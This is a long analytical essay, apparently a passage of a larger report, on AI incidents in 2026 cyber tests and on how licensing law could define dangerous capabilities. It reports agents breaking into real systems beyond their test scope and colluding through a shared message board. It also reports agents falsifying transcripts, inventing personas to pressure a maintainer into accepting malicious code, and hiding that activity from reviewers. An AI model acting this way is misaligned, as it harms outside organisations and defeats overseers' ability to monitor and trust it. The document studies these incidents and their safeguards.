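The test didn't measure whether agents would attack a real company in order to pass. OpenAI created an evaluation of this only after the incident, and found that the model's propensity to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The model's ability to break in was presumably unchanged, so the new evaluation seems to measure mostly propensity.

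The test also had faults. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR says the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Impossible tasks probably caused the attack, though this evidence doesn't prove it.

The agents' ability to organise themselves is the best candidate for a capability missing from the lists. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. METR thinks the agents together reached results that none could have reached alone, so a test of a single agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

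The 2023 list did note that other AI systems might supply abilities a model lacked, but that falls well short of anticipating hundreds of separately launched agents finding each other and dividing up the work. OpenAI knew its models could cooperate, because it trains them to do so for its products. It believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of this training, which makes even this gap partly a matter of propensity.

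METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact the report, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The record shows such extensive cooperation by the agents under investigation that only a very large error would change the general picture.

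### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, at three organisations in all. In each run, the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

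The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on, in two cases after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Its malicious software ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

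Cyber-offence was on the 2023 list, but Anthropic had dropped its own cyber category in February, about two months before the earliest of these incidents. A cyber threshold probably wouldn't have helped, because the models used basic techniques and the breaches occurred inside the kind of test that Anthropic would have used to apply it.

The models in this case did damage partly because they couldn't tell tests from real use. The one that worked out the difference and acted on it caused less trouble than it might have. This also complicates the entry on situational awareness in the 2023 paper, which lists it as a dangerous capability because a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only when watched. An evaluator who marked a model down for situational awareness would have rated that model as more dangerous.

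Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the exercise asked while acting on a false belief the exercise had given them. This explanation fits much of the evidence, though it is also convenient for a company that sells the models. It fits Opus 4.7's behaviour least well, and Anthropic acknowledges that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. Anthropic also cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison, so the newest model's better behaviour may not be a trend.

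### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's case partly tests Anthropic's explanation, because it involved the same model, Mythos 5, but AISI had deliberately left the internet open. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in late July that ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in total, to compare the networks. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run.

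In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Another agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, as had happened on a larger scale at OpenAI.

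By these counts, Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models didn't do so in their 44 runs. The percentages are less reliable than they look because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

Deception, manipulation and cyber-offence were all on the 2023 list. AISI doesn't sell models and has no tracked categories of its own. Of the two developers involved, neither tracked persuasion and only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. The exercise was designed to measure how well models attack simulated networks, not whether they would deceive a stranger to get through one.

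The set-up was again partly to blame, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain the behaviour. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

AISI also had a warning before the activity, which ran from 25 to 28 July. OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

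### A capability, a propensity or a bad test

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's breaches | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 2023 list? | Breaking in and breaking out, yes; organising a large group of agents, only loosely | Yes | Yes |
| Tracked by the developer? | Cyberattack, yes; undermining safeguards, under research | Cyberattack, no | Cyberattack, by OpenAI only; persuasion, by neither developer |
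| What the test measured | Skill at exploiting software flaws | Skill at breaking into a simulated target | Skill at attacking simulated networks |
| What it didn't measure | Willingness to attack outsiders; unauthorised cooperation | Willingness to stop at a real target | Willingness to deceive real people |
| Faults in the set-up | Impossible tasks, a shared service, no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Internet open by mistake, a prompt that denied it | Some misleading prompts, monitoring not built for the test |

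On this reading, all three cases involved an unmeasured propensity and a faulty test, while a capability missing from the lists explains at most part of one. CSIS similarly argues that danger and misalignment can occur separately, and treats the Hugging Face attack as a case where a model was both dangerous and misaligned. Dangerous-capability evaluations deliberately set propensity aside. That is reasonable when the worry is a human attacker, who supplies the bad intentions, but it worked badly here because the model under test was also the attacker.

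Each case also depended on something the agents could reach, whether a shared service, an open connection or a public website. Risk analysts call these affordances, as distinct from capabilities and propensities. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and pay less systematic attention to affordances and the setting in which a model runs. The incidents support that criticism more strongly than they support adding a tenth capability to the list of nine.

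The three incidents provide very little evidence about the other categories, because they all happened in cyber tests, where an agent can do the whole task on a computer and leaves detailed records. They don't show that the biological categories are complete.

### How hindsight makes a list look complete

The "yes" answers in the table are generous, because after an event a broad heading can be stretched to cover almost anything. "Self-proliferation" is an example. The 2023 description includes earning money as well as breaking out. While preparing its attack, Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. A defender of the list could count that as earning money and its use of the open internet as breaking out, and conclude that the incident had been foreseen. But Anthropic found no attempt by any of its models to deliberately escape or to copy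 itself elsewhere, and copying itself is what most people fear when they talk about self-proliferation.

A critic can do the reverse and describe an incident too narrowly for any list to include it, for example as "hundreds of agents cooperating to fool a scorer that wasn't checking what they thought it was". Every event is new at that level of detail. So whether the lists missed something depends on how one describes what happened, and everyone chooses the description after the fact.

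A fairer way to judge the list is to ask what an evaluator would have done with it in June. Someone who took the cyber-offence entry seriously would have run a test like ExploitGym, as OpenAI did. The persuasion entry might have led them to test whether a model could talk a volunteer into approving bad code, but probably not whether it would decide to do so by itself during a network exercise. By this standard the list does well on the ability to break in, moderately on deception and poorly on cooperation between agents. Evaluators could avoid arguing about this afterwards by writing down in advance which observations would count under each heading.

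Claims about safeguards need the same caution. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching this sort of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch the next unexpected behaviour.

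### What incident databases leave out

Evaluators could look for gaps more systematically by reading collections of past incidents. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many such databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that got the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Even a complete database would omit kinds of incidents that haven't happened yet.

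This summer's incidents show that the record depends heavily on who looks. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic searched only because OpenAI had published. If either company had kept quiet, such events might look much rarer in a database. A developer that kept poor logs and didn't search for incidents would appear to have had none.

The raw counts are also misleading, because neither is an estimate of how often models behave this way. Anthropic found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. The rates differ by a factor of roughly 1,900, but Anthropic was searching a huge and varied archive for a particular kind of failure, and AISI was running one hard exercise with internet access deliberately allowed.

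The labels also involve interpretation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A researcher counting malfunctions would include the case, but one looking for models that knowingly attacked real targets might not search under that label.

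Better investigations would make the records more useful. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish the conditions under which an incident happened, which safeguards were active, whether different copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour back to particular training runs. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic and AISI have said they plan to have METR review their cases, which might help to show whether the behaviour came from a bad set-up or from the model's own tendencies.

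### Searching without a fixed target

Evaluators can look for harmful behaviour before an incident occurs through exploratory red-teaming, in which they ask people to find it without a fixed task or pass mark. The testers can follow up anything odd, which a scored exam doesn't allow. But they tend to look where they have expertise, as OpenAI admitted when it recruited specialists to test GPT-4.

Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune proposed automating this kind of search in 2025. In their method, automated capability discovery, one AI model invents tasks, a second attempts them, and the results guide the next round of tasks. The search can turn up abilities that no person thought to name, and it is much cheaper than hiring experts. But it still depends on which tasks the first model invents. It also examines one model at a time, so it would be unlikely to reveal what a thousand agents do when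 they share a service.

Engineers have older methods that start from the system instead of the model's skills. In a hazard and operability study, a team writes down how each part of a system should work, then uses a fixed set of guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to imagine how it could deviate. For each deviation, they look for causes, consequences and controls. Part of a study of a sealed cyber test might look like this invented example.

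| Intended design | Guideword | Deviation | What the team would need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange no information | More | Agents pass messages | Which services do they share? |
| Agents have no internet access | More | A connection exists | Who has checked every route? |
| Each task has a solution | No | The task is impossible | What does an agent do when it runs out of permitted options? |
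| Staff watch the agents as they work | Less | Staff read the records later | How much could happen first? |

Each of these deviations occurred in at least one of the three cases, but the rows are easy to write in hindsight. If a team in June had identified 20 features of the test and applied seven guidewords to each, it would have had 140 questions, most of them unproductive, and no way of knowing which four would matter. The method's main advantage is that people using it have to ask about dull things like shared services, which no list of capabilities would lead them to check.

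Ziosi and colleagues describe several attempts to adapt such methods to AI, but note that the original methods suit systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) break an AI system down into aspects, including its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, and then trace how these could lead to harm. This would cover the open connections that capability lists omit. Koessler and Schuett suggest working backwards from a feared outcome to its possible causes, but caution that this works poorly when causes reinforce one another, as in races between companies. Agents that pick up goals from other agents seem to pose a similar problem.

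### From an alert to 19 findings

Monitoring has produced the clearest results of any search method so far. In AISI's case, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system on 28 July through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal to the public software project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they scanned the records of all 122 runs automatically, and experts reviewed them by hand.

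The reviewers then identified the 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and assessed each one's potential to cause real harm. They found behaviour that AISI says it had never seen before, including attempts to manipulate real people. No one had written a test for this behaviour, so a scored evaluation would have measured only how far each agent got through the network.

The process depended partly on luck, because an agent that had stuck to ordinary web traffic might not have set off the alert. Reviewers also have to trust the records, but METR found that OpenAI's agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. AISI hadn't explicitly told its agents to avoid manipulating people, so the reviewers had to decide what was out of scope.

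Developers can watch released models in much the same way. This matters because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products and large numbers of people use it. CSIS therefore recommends repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs for the AI systems that government agencies buy. But monitoring after release may find a harm only once someone has suffered it, and a developer can't watch a model that people run on their own machines.

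All these methods produce findings, but people still have to decide which ones deserve a safeguard. An automated search might find that a model is unusually good at impersonating a town clerk, and a guideword study might produce 140 possible deviations. To choose among them, people need some idea of what counts as dangerous, which they lacked when they wrote the lists.

OpenAI's experience shows what can happen when they don't decide. In late May, more than a month before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access. The search had in effect succeeded, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant. They fixed the faults they knew about and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had built another board.

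OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers cases where staff are still unsure, but only if somebody has already decided which kinds of behaviour should set off a severe alert. In May, an agent leaving notes for other agents did not set one off.

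## Legal texts: what unclear targets do to standards and licensing

OpenAI can decide internally which kinds of behaviour should set off a severe alert, and change that decision a month later. A licensing authority has much less freedom, because its decisions bind companies that disagree with it. Applicants have to know what they must show to get a licence, and the authority has to be able to defend a refusal in court.

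Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that could "significantly assist" novices in making a biological weapon. The authority refuses a licence because the model beats virologists on written tests. The company appeals and presents a laboratory trial like the one from the summer of 2025, in which novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. Both sides have real evidence. If the law doesn't specify which kind of test counts, the judge has to decide what the legislature meant, and so has to settle a definition that specialists couldn't agree on.

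Licensing decisions also depend on who bears the burden of proof, because a company can't prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic couldn't determine in 2025 whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its weapons threshold. A licensing authority would have had to refuse that model a licence if the company bore the burden, and grant one if the authority did.

Courts already hear disputes like this about much simpler products. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a case about the phrase "small electric motor" in an American energy law. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the phrase covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Horsepower is easy to measure, unlike danger, but manufacturers still sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The department won, partly because courts then had to defer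 to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, so a judge would now compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the law.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for AI licensing at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the same month that Shevlane and colleagues published their list of nine dangerous capabilities. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted independent audits and dangerous-capability evaluations that a model would have to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

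Senator Jon Ossoff asked Sam Altman what the law should cover. Altman replied that a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but that he would prefer to license models that can do "x y and z", and that Congress should decide which abilities those were. Ossoff pressed him for the list. Altman offered to send one later, then named influencing people's behaviour or beliefs, helping to create novel biological agents, and "things like that".

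Ossoff had invited him to improvise, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a draft law. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, one of his two examples, less than two years later, in April 2025. If Congress had written both examples into a statute, OpenAI would have needed a licence for an ability that it no longer thought deserved a threshold, until Congress changed the law.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a licensing law, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which is available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The law would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting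 incidents.

These conditions require companies to have a testing programme, but the senators didn't specify which results should lead to a refusal. A company could test carefully, discover that its model was very good at designing pathogens, and still not know whether it would get a licence. The one example, GPT-4, is also out of date. Many models have surpassed it since 2023, so a law that used it as the threshold would now cover a large part of the industry.

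The Center for AI Policy, which supported the framework, asked in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* for legislation with specific criteria for which systems need a licence. The group's 2024 model bill included among its criteria a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. An SAT score would be easy to check, but it measures schoolwork rather than dangerous capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise observed that the government would have to define the key elements before it could license anyone.

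The most detailed case for licensing came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted to regulate "frontier AI", which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They gave four examples:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
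- producing and spreading highly persuasive, personalised disinformation with little instruction
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented and catastrophic power
- evading human control through deception

They called these "just a few salient possibilities" and said it wasn't clear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous". They also thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and wanted to reserve licensing for activities where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate.

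Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to release a model, and perhaps another to train one. A training licence would be useful because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally first. Regulators in other fields do something similar, for example by requiring a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft. But the authority would have to decide whether to grant a training licence before there was a model to test. They therefore wanted a definition that a company could apply to its plans, such as the data, algorithms and computing power it intended to use, but they knew of no rigorous way to predict from such plans whether a model would be dangerous.

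Anderljung and colleagues considered several ways to define "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" in law. Expert regulators could keep a list and revise it as they learn, much as US officials do with pathogens. But a list might be too rigid for the pace of AI, and regulators might keep adding entries until it overburdened developers. Legislators could restrain them by naming factors to consider, such as the likely scale and probability of the harm, though these would be very hard to estimate and people would argue over the estimates. Anderljung and colleagues were optimistic that someone would find a good enough definition, but none of their own options fully satisfied them.

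### What a drug regulator knows

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman, asked for a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes the FDA's reviews work. Under the FDA's method, which the paper calls approval regulation, the regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the product may go on sale. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would set for itself. The company will need approval for its next drug too, so it has good reason to test thoroughly and keep the regulator's trust.

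This works partly because everyone knows what the product is. A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so the regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of people who take it. Regulators also know most of the ways a drug can hurt someone. For example, many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have established ways to measure liver damage and estimate its likelihood.

Customers can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much they can change before it becomes a new product that needs a new licence. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can list the possible harms, let alone assign them probabilities. They cite the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. An authority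 that licensed models against a fixed list of capabilities could make the same mistake, and its approval would reassure people who had no other information.

Another difference is that a rejected drug mostly sits on a shelf, where it does little harm, while someone can still steal and run a rejected model's files. Rejecting a model therefore protects the public only if the company also guards those files.

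Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing AI. The FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology, and tests of AI models could improve in the same way. They also acknowledge flaws in the FDA's system. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. An AI authority might be tempted to license doubtful cases on condition that the company does more tests later, and it would need a better way to enforce such promises.

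Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief by Guha and colleagues, is more sceptical of licensing. They argue that it would require a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who needs a licence, and standards for evaluations before release, which would all take months or years to establish. They also worry that licensing would burden developers who have few resources, hinder useful safety research and leave the market to a handful of rich companies. Vague criteria would probably concentrate the market further, because a large company can afford tests and lawyers for every plausible reading of the law.

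Other critics would regulate uses of AI instead. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the Senate hearing that rules should apply to AI in particular contexts, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. This works well for a hiring tool, because the employer and its purpose are known. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that people can use the same system to write a joke or to commit election fraud, and she didn't see how the law would distinguish between the two uses. Her objection is even stronger for weapons, because a terrorist won't tell regulators what the system is for.

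A government could also license companies instead of models, as Anderljung and colleagues mention. Companies are much easier to identify than dangerous models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a regulator that chose companies by size would still have to tell them which dangers to look for.

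### Computing power as a stand-in

Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to cover. Developers know the approximate number before training starts, outsiders can check it fairly easily, and models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. The best-known laws and bills used this measure in different ways.

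| Text | Operations used in training | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | An interim rule, until the Commerce Department wrote a better one |
| California's SB 1047, draft of May 2024 | More than 10²⁶ | Also covers models likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024 |
| California's SB 1047, final version, vetoed | More than 10²⁶ at first, with a regulator able to change the number from 2027 | Covers a model only if training cost over $100 million |
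| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold |

The two versions of SB 1047 look alike, but their coverage would have changed in opposite directions over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2024, that the price of computing halves in two years, and that better algorithms make each operation three times as productive every year. In 2026 a developer could then use 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations for $95 million. The resulting model would match one trained with about 17 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024, because each operation would be nine times as productive. The final version wouldn't have covered this model, because training it cost less than $100 million. The May draft would have covered it, along with much smaller models that matched one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

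*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* identifies the underlying weakness as the use of computing power as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. If either proxy fails, the threshold can stop tracking the danger. This happened in the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and officials had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

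Anderljung and colleagues suggest using a formula to lower a computing threshold as algorithms improve. That would keep the threshold up to date, but it wouldn't help an examiner decide which of a model's abilities to test. Computing power is a reasonable way to choose which developers to examine and to exempt small ones, which is roughly how Anderljung and colleagues would use it.

Unfamiliarity is a more interesting stand-in for danger. US law requires a company to get permission before it manufactures a "new" chemical, meaning one that isn't on the government's list of existing chemicals. A similar rule for AI would cover any model that regulators don't yet understand, and would stop covering models as they became familiar. This is the only approach in the legal literature above that directly addresses unforeseen dangers, because regulators don't have to name the danger first.

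But someone has to decide when two models are alike. Anderljung and colleagues considered regulating only models more capable than those already shown to be safe, and found that a new model might use less computing power than a safe one and still be more dangerous because of a better algorithm or better data. Even a well-known model can become much more capable when given better tools, as GPT-4 Turbo did.

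### One unlisted ability under several texts

Some legal texts describe dangerous abilities, using three main techniques. Large-scale persuasion is a good test of these techniques because Altman proposed it as a licensing threshold and developers disagree about whether it belongs on their lists. Suppose a campaign group uses a model to persuade two million people to refuse a vaccine, and thousands of them die.

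Besides its computing threshold, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had a broad definition of a "dual-use foundation model". It covered models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. It gave three examples, introduced by "such as": making it much easier for non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

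Persuasion isn't among the examples, but thousands of deaths from a preventable disease are plainly a matter of public health. A lawyer deciding whether the order covered this case would turn to the examples, because courts usually read general words in light of the list beside them. Lawyers call this rule *ejusdem generis*, "of the same kind", when the general words come at the end. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard had destroyed a "tangible object" under a law that referred to "any record, document, or tangible object". The court ruled for the fisherman because the neighbouring words suggested objects that store information.

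The rule has less force after "such as", which signals that the list is incomplete, but a judge would probably still ask what the examples have in common. They might all involve weapons, sabotage or machines out of control, in which case persuasion would not count. Or they might all be cases where the model removes an obstacle that used to prevent a disaster. Persuasion could then count, since no campaign could previously afford to hold two million private conversations. Both answers fit the examples equally well, so the judge would need a view of what makes a capability dangerous to choose between them, and the examples were supposed to provide that view.

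No court ever had to choose between interpretations of the order. The Trump administration revoked it on its first day in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026).

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" by both the scale of the harm and how it comes about. It is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

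The vaccine campaign would fall outside this definition no matter how many people died. The campaigners controlled the model throughout, and the definition has no general wording that a judge could read broadly enough to cover the case. The routes also exclude some harms that companies track. If a criminal gang directs each step of an AI-assisted cyberattack, the attack has human oversight, so it doesn't fit the route for cyberattacks.

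New York's legislature took a similar approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, but set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Both laws are much easier to apply than the executive order was, because a developer can read the routes and know what to test. But they leave out any route the legislators didn't think of.

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines in general terms to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can consider seven criteria, including test results and the number of users. The number of users is useful because some harms grow with a model's reach even when its abilities don't change.

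The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must assess all four and look for others. The vaccine campaign would count as harmful manipulation. If the drafters had left manipulation out, a company that signed would still have had to consider whether its model posed that risk. A court would have less reason to read the general definition narrowly, because the drafters explicitly told companies to look beyond the list.

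| Text | Does it cover the vaccine campaign? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, broad definition | Perhaps | What the three examples have in common |
| SB 53 | No | Little, in this case |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, as harmful manipulation | How persuasive a model must be before the risk is unacceptable |
| Any computing threshold | Only if the model used enough computing | None about the ability, which the threshold ignores |

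The European approach is the best of these for finding dangers because it combines a minimum list with a duty to search. It is less suitable as the only basis for refusing to license a model. An authority that refused because the company hadn't searched hard enough would have to show what a good search looks like, and Stelling and colleagues found little guidance on this in the companies' own policies.

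### A classified test for cyberattack

After revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration introduced its own capability test on 2 June 2026. The new executive order requires officials to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber abilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model" (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The National Security Agency (NSA) administers the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

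Participation in the framework is voluntary. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the framework should let a developer ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details. The order expressly rules out using its section on the framework to create mandatory licensing.

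This is almost the reverse of Biden's definition. It covers one kind of danger instead of an open-ended range, and it relies on a measured result instead of a phrase like "serious risk". It would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model to pass it, and might keep attackers from learning which skills to look for in a model. The disadvantages of secrecy are tolerable in a voluntary scheme, since a company that dislikes the NSA's verdict can ignore it, but they would be serious under licensing. An applicant wouldn't know what it had to show, outside scientists couldn't check whether the benchmark resembled real attacks, and a court reviewing a refusal would have to rely on evidence that the company might not be allowed to see. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers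 and researchers where appropriate, which would help if they did it generously.

### What an auditor should look for

Audits have the same problem. Altman told the Senate that independent experts should check whether a model meets stated safety thresholds and "percentages of performance on question X or Y". An auditor could easily do that once someone had chosen the questions and percentages. Without them, the auditor has to check something else, usually whether the company followed its own procedures.

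SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, which would catch a lapse like xAI's missing model card for Grok 4. But two developers with equally capable models could both pass the audit using different thresholds, and a developer that set its thresholds very high would find it easy to comply.

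Standards could narrow these differences. NIST, the US government's standards institute, published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing the misuse of such models. It advises developers to identify threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and how. An auditor who followed the guidance would ask whether the company had considered the plausible actors and tested the model against them. That is better than asking whether the company has a list, but two auditors could still disagree about which actors are plausible.

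Anderljung and colleagues wanted evaluations to become standardised, objective, cheap and automatable, while giving a strong indication of whether a model has a dangerous capability. These aims can conflict. A set of short hacking exercises is objective and cheap, but it can miss an advance like Claude Mythos Preview's. Laboratory trials with novices provide much more evidence about the real danger, but they take months and give uncertain results. An auditor who has to defend every verdict will tend to prefer the hacking exercises.

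An audit can at least establish whether a company's safety claims rest on properly run tests. Under the European code, it could also examine how the company searched for dangers outside the list. An auditor can ask who took part in the search, which incidents they reviewed, and how they handled strange results, such as agents leaving messages for each other. An auditor can do this without a complete definition of dangerous capabilities, but needs access to records that companies now keep private.

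### How vague words gain a meaning

Many of the law's standards are vague but work well enough, so lawyers may find much of this worry exaggerated. For example, drivers have to take reasonable care, but no statute lists every careless act. Courts decided what reasonable care means case by case, and officials and insurers turned the results into more specific rules. Anderljung and colleagues similarly point out that judges and regulators often rule on vague concepts.

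*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI. It compares broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a named protocol when testing for dangerous capabilities. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but create more uncertainty and need more supervision.

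Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them, and making the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty. They say a regulator might do better with more rules from the start if these assumptions are wrong.

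This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can regulate AI before defining dangerous capabilities, but it works better for supervision than for licensing. A supervisor can tell a company that its tests for manipulation look weak and check again in three months. A licensing authority has to say yes or no while the company waits, and a wrong refusal can cost the company a lot of money.

Vague words also get their meaning from cases. Courts worked out what "reasonable care" means from a huge number of accidents that had already happened, where everyone could see the injury. There are far fewer decisions about dangerous capabilities. To use invented numbers again, if five developers each applied for four licences a year and a tenth of the decisions were contested, there would be two disputed cases a year. Each might involve a different ability, and the catastrophe at issue would not have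 happened. The authority would therefore have to publish its reasons in clear cases as well as disputed ones, with enough of the evidence for the next applicant to learn from them. It would be tempted to keep that evidence secret, as OpenAI did with its internal report on Astra.

The authority would also need people who understand the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and that regulators see hundreds of indicators from each bank every quarter. No AI regulator has comparable staff or data. Without its own experts, an authority would depend on the companies to explain what their results meant, and would gradually come to interpret the vague words as the companies prefer.

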